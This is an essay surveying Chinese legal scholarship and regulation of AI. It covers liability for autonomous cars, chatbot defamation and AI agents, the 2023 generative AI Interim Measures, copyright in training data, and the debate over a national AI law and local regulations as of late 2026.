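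Legislators may go further on traffic offences. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, which went to the national legislature's standing committee on 25 August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations committed while a car is driving itself. The ordinary rules would apply when the system is off or only assists the driver. Liu Xi's description of the draft covers penalties for breaking traffic rules, not compensation. Still, the draft would hold a company responsible when a car has no human driver, without making the car a legal subject.

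### False and harmful output

The court chose a more lenient rule for generative AI. If a chatbot's output falsely states that a real person committed a crime, that person can notify the provider, with proof of identity and some initial evidence. Under Article 7, the provider is liable if it then fails to act promptly to stop the false output. If a user deliberately prompted the AI to produce the false statement, the user is liable, and the victim can also make a claim against a provider that ignored the notice.

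In Cheng's article, Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, explains that output depends on the training data, the model and what each user types, and that there is far too much of it for a provider to check in advance. The drafters borrowed the "safe harbour" rule for websites, which ordinarily protects a host that removes unlawful posts once it learns of them. Jiang reports that courts may still hold a provider liable without a notice if it ignores obvious infringement.

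The comparison with websites is imperfect. The person who wrote an unlawful post can be sued, but no person wrote the chatbot's false accusation. The court's approach therefore creates a small responsibility gap, because there may be nobody to sue until the victim sends a notice. Victims may also never learn what a chatbot has told strangers about them. And while a website can delete a post, a model may repeat the same false claim in different words.

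The court is stricter about imitation. In 2018 Wang warned that an AI that copied someone's voice or gestures without consent might infringe that person's rights. Under Article 4 of the opinion, people can now sue over a recognisable synthetic copy of their voice made without their consent, unless a statute allows the copy.

Wang had also asked who should be liable when an AI infringes copyright, and whether to treat it as product liability or pursue the robot's owner. The court has not adopted either approach as a general rule. According to *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (Liu Yan, 2026), judges match liability to each party's control and duty of care. They consider who supplied the training data, what part each party played in making the output, what precautions they took and how much they earned. The copyright owner must show that the AI produced the output and that it is substantially similar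 to the protected work. A developer who denies infringement must then produce facts about the training data and how the model works, because outsiders cannot get them.

Developers have an extra defence if they released a module as free open-source software and disclosed its functions and safety risks. Courts may then find them not liable, as the *People's Court Daily* (2026) explains in *以人为本智能向善*. Shen justifies this partly by the developers' lack of control over later uses. The defence makes sense for a volunteer who publishes a small tool, but it also means that a victim's compensation may depend on whether the maker of the final product has enough money.

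### Humanoid robots and AI agents

Liability was another theme of *Oriental Law*'s 2024 humanoid robot issue, according to Sun Jianwei. Humanoid robots fall on both sides of the division the court later drew, because they have bodies and can also generate speech. Product liability applies if a care robot drops a patient, but the notice rule for generative AI seems to fit better if the robot tells visitors that the patient is a thief. The case is harder if the robot's language model misunderstands a request and the robot breaks the patient's arm while moving them. Sun Haoliang justifies the division by saying that generative AI mainly outputs information and does not directly cause physical injury, which points to product liability here.

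AI agents raise the opposite problem. An agent that deletes a company's files has no body and has not defamed anyone, so neither special rule clearly applies. Unless a contract or another statute applies, a court would probably fall back on the fault rule in Article 3. The more independently the agent worked, the harder it would be to show that its user could have foreseen and prevented the mistake, and the more the case would depend on the developer's precautions. If both the user and the developer had taken reasonable care, the company would bear the loss itself.

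## How should China regulate generative AI and write a national AI law?

Regulation is meant to prevent accidents, whereas liability rules mostly apply after them. Chinese jurists disagree about how much regulation AI needs and whether it belongs in one statute. *Oriental Law* published a general framework for regulating AI two years before ChatGPT appeared.

### Zhang Wenxian's legal order for an intelligent society

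Zhang Wenxian, a prominent legal theorist, published *构建智能社会的法律秩序* (Building the Legal Order of an Intelligent Society) in the fifth issue of 2020. Sun Jianwei quotes its claim that big data, cloud computing, blockchain and AI have badly shaken the existing order and given strong momentum to a new one. A 2022 English article by Zhang contains nearly the same sentence and appears to be a version of the Chinese text.

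In the English article, Zhang describes a series of legal orders, built around land in agricultural society, the market in industrial society, the network in information society and the algorithm in the intelligent society now emerging. Zhang thinks this emerging society suffers from a "governance deficit" and needs a new legal order that is scientific, people-centred, just and inclusive, and in which different parts of society share the work of governing.

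Hardly anyone would oppose these aims, so they do little to settle hard cases. If a hospital used an algorithm to decide which patients see a specialist first, for example, a people-centred rule might give patients a right to an explanation, give doctors a veto or forbid the practice altogether. A legislator could use Zhang's framework to identify what matters, but not to choose among these rules.

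Sun thinks courts can deal with many new digital problems by reading old terms such as "space" and "property" more broadly, but sees something new in how the state regulates. It now places duties on online platforms, which carry them out in code. For example, officials don't have to pursue everyone who writes a banned post if websites must block it. This gives Zhang's remark about algorithms a more practical meaning. China took a similar approach to chatbots.

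### The Interim Measures of 2023

On 13 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other departments published the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. The lawyer Li Yingli (2024) writes in *机遇与挑战｜生成式人工智能法律合规* that these were the first administrative rules to take effect anywhere in the world that specifically govern generative AI. Ding Wenjie notes that the measures define the technology as models that can generate content such as text, images, audio and video.

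The Measures apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China. According to a guide in *Legal Landscapes* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, partners at the law firm Shihui, these companies must use lawful training data, protect personal information and prevent discriminatory or unlawful output. They must also handle complaints, correct mistakes and protect minors. Some also need a security assessment.

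A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also file it with the regulator. A firm that builds its product on someone else's model needs only a simpler registration if that model has already been filed and the firm does not train it further. A start-up that fine-tunes the same model on its own collection of news articles must complete the full filing.

Regulators treat a company as the producer of what its AI writes, so the company has to filter output in advance. The Supreme People's Court's notice rule for civil claims is milder, so a regulator can act against a company over an answer before the person it harmed can sue. The two rules have different purposes, but victims may find the result odd.

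### Training instead of control

Wang Peiran's *从控制走向训导*, in the sixth issue of 2023, is about governing general AI and what the subtitle calls its "intuition". "General AI" need not mean a machine that surpasses humans at everything; Ding had written in the previous issue that the age of general AI had quietly arrived with generative AI.

The title proposes moving from control to *xundao* (训导), the way a teacher instructs and disciplines pupils. There is a good technical reason to look beyond control. Engineers can forbid a conventional program to do something by adding a line of code, but a language model answers from patterns it learned in training, and nobody can list in advance everything it might write. A filter for banned words will miss a dangerous answer that uses none of them. Further training can change how the model tends to respond, including to questions its makers never thought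 of.

Compliance with a law based on training would be hard to check. A regulator can test whether a filter blocks a particular phrase, but a model that gives good answers in a test may still answer other questions badly. The law would also have to specify who sets the standard and what happens when a model that met it still causes harm. Control and training are also less opposed than the title suggests, since the Interim Measures require a provider that discovers unlawful output to stop it and correct the model, for instance by training it further.

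### Is it lawful to train a model on protected works?

Developers train models on enormous collections of text and images, much of it under copyright. They load and analyse these works and store them on servers. Ye Zhihao, Zhao Yuxian and Lu Lifeng (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, warn in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* that a court may well find that this infringes the reproduction right, the copyright owner's exclusive right to make copies. The Interim Measures do not help, because they require training data to be lawful but leave the meaning of "lawful" to copyright law.

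In *重塑复制权*, published in the sixth issue of 2024, Shi Xiaoxue proposed making AI training lawful by reshaping the reproduction right itself. This approach is attractive because if the law did not count a copy made only for a machine to learn from as a reproduction, developers would need neither permission nor a special exception.

Other jurists would keep the right as it is and add an exception. Cao Xinming and Fan Ye (2024), in *生成式人工智能数据训练的合理使用规则研究*, argue that developers cannot negotiate licences for so many works, and that a statutory licence, under which developers would pay a set fee without asking permission, would cost too much to administer. They prefer fair use, which requires neither permission nor payment. The Copyright Law ends its list of permitted uses with an open-ended item, and they would use it to write an exception for AI training into the law's implementing regulations.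 The exception would not apply where training interfered with the normal use of a work or unreasonably harmed its owner.

Liu Xiaochun (2024) argues in *生成式人工智能数据训练中的"非作品性使用"及其合法性证成* that training falls outside copyright because it does not use a work as a work. Liu also argues that copyright owners need no compensation, because AI shifts their incentives without weakening them overall. That may be true of authors as a group, but an illustrator whose clients now use an image generator may still lose income.

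Redefining the reproduction right is riskier than creating an exception to it, because the right protects authors against far more than AI. If the new definition is too broad, a company might copy a whole library of novels for training and owe the novelists nothing, even if its model then writes books that compete with theirs. With an exception, a court can still refuse to apply it in such a case, but developers may not know whether they qualify until somebody sues. Neither solution settles what happens when a model's output closely resembles a protected work, which is a separate question from whether the training was lawful.

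### Sun Jianwei's criticism

Sun thinks that much Chinese writing on digital law follows a formula, responding to a new technology by listing its risks and then proposing remedies. Sun does not object to this in principle, but complains that writers often assemble the list from the known risks of older technologies and propose remedies that do not match it. Some even propose rules for risks they have only imagined. In Sun's view, the growing number of articles has added little knowledge.

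Many of these proposals are also too crude for officials or judges to use. Sun quotes Yuan Zeng, who had opened the journal's debate on legal personality in 2017 and complained in 2023 that scholars had produced little of use on how to carry out cautious supervision of platforms or test algorithms in a regulatory "sandbox", a trial under relaxed rules. Sun gives several reasons:

- Some problems cross borders, and scholars cannot make governments cooperate.
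- Most jurists have no technical training.
- Other academics judge the articles, so authors have little reason to care whether anyone outside universities can use them.

As a remedy, Sun suggests that journals favour articles that examine a small, real problem thoroughly, and that they choose some reviewers who know the technology.

The criticism would be stronger if Sun named the offending articles or counted them. An editor can hardly be expected to name them, but without names or a count, readers can't tell whether the formula describes most of the field or only its weakest part.

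Shi's article on training data does fairly well on the test. It starts from one legal obstacle and proposes changing the rule that creates it. It also concerns a dispute that courts and companies already face. Its practical use is less certain because the proposal needs the legislature, as a judge can interpret the reproduction right but can hardly redesign it. As late as July 2026, a leading scholar still listed the lawful use of training data among the areas most lacking rules. The rival proposals had not solved the problem either, so this is no reason to prefer them.

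### Official plans and scholars' drafts

The State Council and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese statutes, each publish a legislative plan every year. The State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed an AI law among the drafts it was preparing to submit. Listing a law in a plan does not set a binding deadline for it, and no AI law followed.

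Academics meanwhile wrote their own drafts, which have chapters and numbered articles and can look like government bills in translation but have no official standing. A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced the first well-known one in August 2023. That draft, translated by DigiChina as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), would require a permit for AI on a "negative list" of riskier products and services. In March 2024 another group, which included Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law, published a draft that would put heavier duties on "critical AI". Both drafts regulate by risk, but the permit requirement would let the state stop a product before anyone uses it, a decision that duties mostly leave to the company.

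The State Council's and the Standing Committee's legislative plans for 2026 came out on 11 May, according to Chen Lei (2026) in *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, an interview with two scholars in *Legal Daily*. The State Council called for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. It also called for laws on the foundations of AI, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses of AI. The Standing Committee was more reserved, asking the bodies concerned to study and draft AI legislation and saying that it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed.

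### One general law or many narrow rules?

*Oriental Law* seems to have played only a small part in the argument over the statute. Sun cites six pieces from the journal, none of them mainly about a national AI law. Zhao Jingwu's 2024 article on what kind of AI law China needs, the only one in Sun's notes with that question in its title, appeared in another Shanghai journal. Some of the clearest statements of the two positions come from the legal press and practising lawyers.

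Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one of the scholars in Chen's interview, defends passing narrow rules first and a unified law later. AI raises different problems in a hospital than in a bank, and Zhi thinks separate rules can fit each, whereas a general law that tries to cover everything may end up as vague principles. Legislators can also learn what works from court cases and local experiments. Zhi would delay the general law until they understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work.

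The technology may keep changing too fast for anyone to meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues argue that ministry rules alone cannot remove the industry's main obstacles. The rules do not settle who owns training data or shares in the profits from it, or how to divide liability between a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the user. AI agents and robots make the question of liability more urgent.

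This is the best argument for legislation, because a ministry cannot rewrite the Copyright Law or the Civil Code. But the legislature could amend them without passing a comprehensive AI law. Zhi agrees that the gaps on training data, intellectual property and liability need filling now, and would also move the rules on algorithm filing and safety assessment to a higher legal level. The disagreement is mainly about whether to put all this in one statute soon.

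Dai Xin, a vice-dean of Peking University's law school and the other scholar in the interview, suggests that the law should mainly provide a framework. It would list the values and interests that everyone in the industry must consider, and set out who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Such a law could be short and would not go out of date with every new model. It would also leave the hardest choices to whoever it authorized to make them.

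Both scholars want room for innovation as well as safety. Zhi would put support for innovation first, using regulatory sandboxes and tolerating honest mistakes. He would also forbid the misuse of personal data and guard against algorithmic discrimination. Dai would set a minimum safety standard and let companies experiment as long as they meet it. Neither explains in the interview what should happen when a promising product fails to meet that minimum.

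Calls for a law have continued. In December 2025 Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law, called in *Legal Daily* for progress on AI legislation, according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025). Chen Lu's *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026) reports that Yang Xiangbin, who heads the Justice Ministry's bureau for public legal services, did the same at a conference on international commercial law. These calls show official interest, but Yang's remarks at a commercial law conference don't show that a bill is close.

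### The rules in force in late 2026

China has no comprehensive AI law. The revised Cybersecurity Law is the first statute with a clause specifically on AI, according to the internet regulator's website, in 中国网信网's *E法同行 向上向海｜立法有民意，反诈护民生，智能当向善* (2026). It also mentions the regulations on network data security, which set duties for generative AI providers that process data. Most of the detail is in narrower national rules, which Wang and colleagues list:

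| Rules | What they cover |
|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation | Filing and security assessment for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Deep synthesis | Identity checks, content management and labels for synthetic media such as deepfakes |
| Generative AI (the Interim Measures) | Chatbots, image generators and similar services offered to the public |
| Labelling | Visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden markers in its files |
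| Ethics review (trial) | The first national system for reviewing the ethics of AI work |
| Humanlike interaction, in force since 15 July 2026 | AI companions, including protection of minors and prevention of addiction |
| Digital virtual humans (draft) | Personality rights, personal information and disclosure of identity |

Local governments are also legislating. Shenzhen and Shanghai adopted the first local AI regulations in 2022, and many others have since drafted their own. In *瞭望丨AI立法地方探路*, Zhang Shuning, Zhang Xuan and Li Xiaoling (2026) report that Jiangsu province and the cities of Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi and Xiamen had begun formally reviewing their drafts by October 2026. Guangzhou was nearing a third reading, while Hangzhou and Guangdong province had sought public comment.

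Nearly all of these are titled as regulations to promote the industry, but they also restrict it. Shenzhen and Shanghai had already classified AI by risk. High-risk uses need a prior assessment, while lower-risk ones need only prior disclosure and face controls afterwards. The new drafts keep this approach and put more weight on how people use AI. Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow limited trials of new products whose risks are still uncertain.

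Some drafts turn general principles into duties that people could rely on. Jiangsu's would require providers to explain, on request and in plain terms, algorithmic decisions that may affect people's interests in fields such as health care, finance and justice. In the hospital example above, the patient could get an explanation, but a doctor would not necessarily be able to veto the decision. Hangzhou's draft is meant to stop employers from using AI as a pretext for abusive layoffs. It also has rules for officials who use AI in public decisions, including a requirement to keep a traceable record of the process.

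The scholars and local legislators whom Zhang, Zhang and Li interviewed wanted national law, rather than local rules, to deal with citizens' rights, responsibility for AI and problems that cross provincial borders. Some proposed that it should first state that AI has no legal personality and that humans are responsible, and then divide that responsibility between providers, deployers and users. The opening statement would be easy to write because it would not change existing law. Dividing responsibility would be much harder, because the company that trains a model may know nothing about the products others build with it or who uses them.
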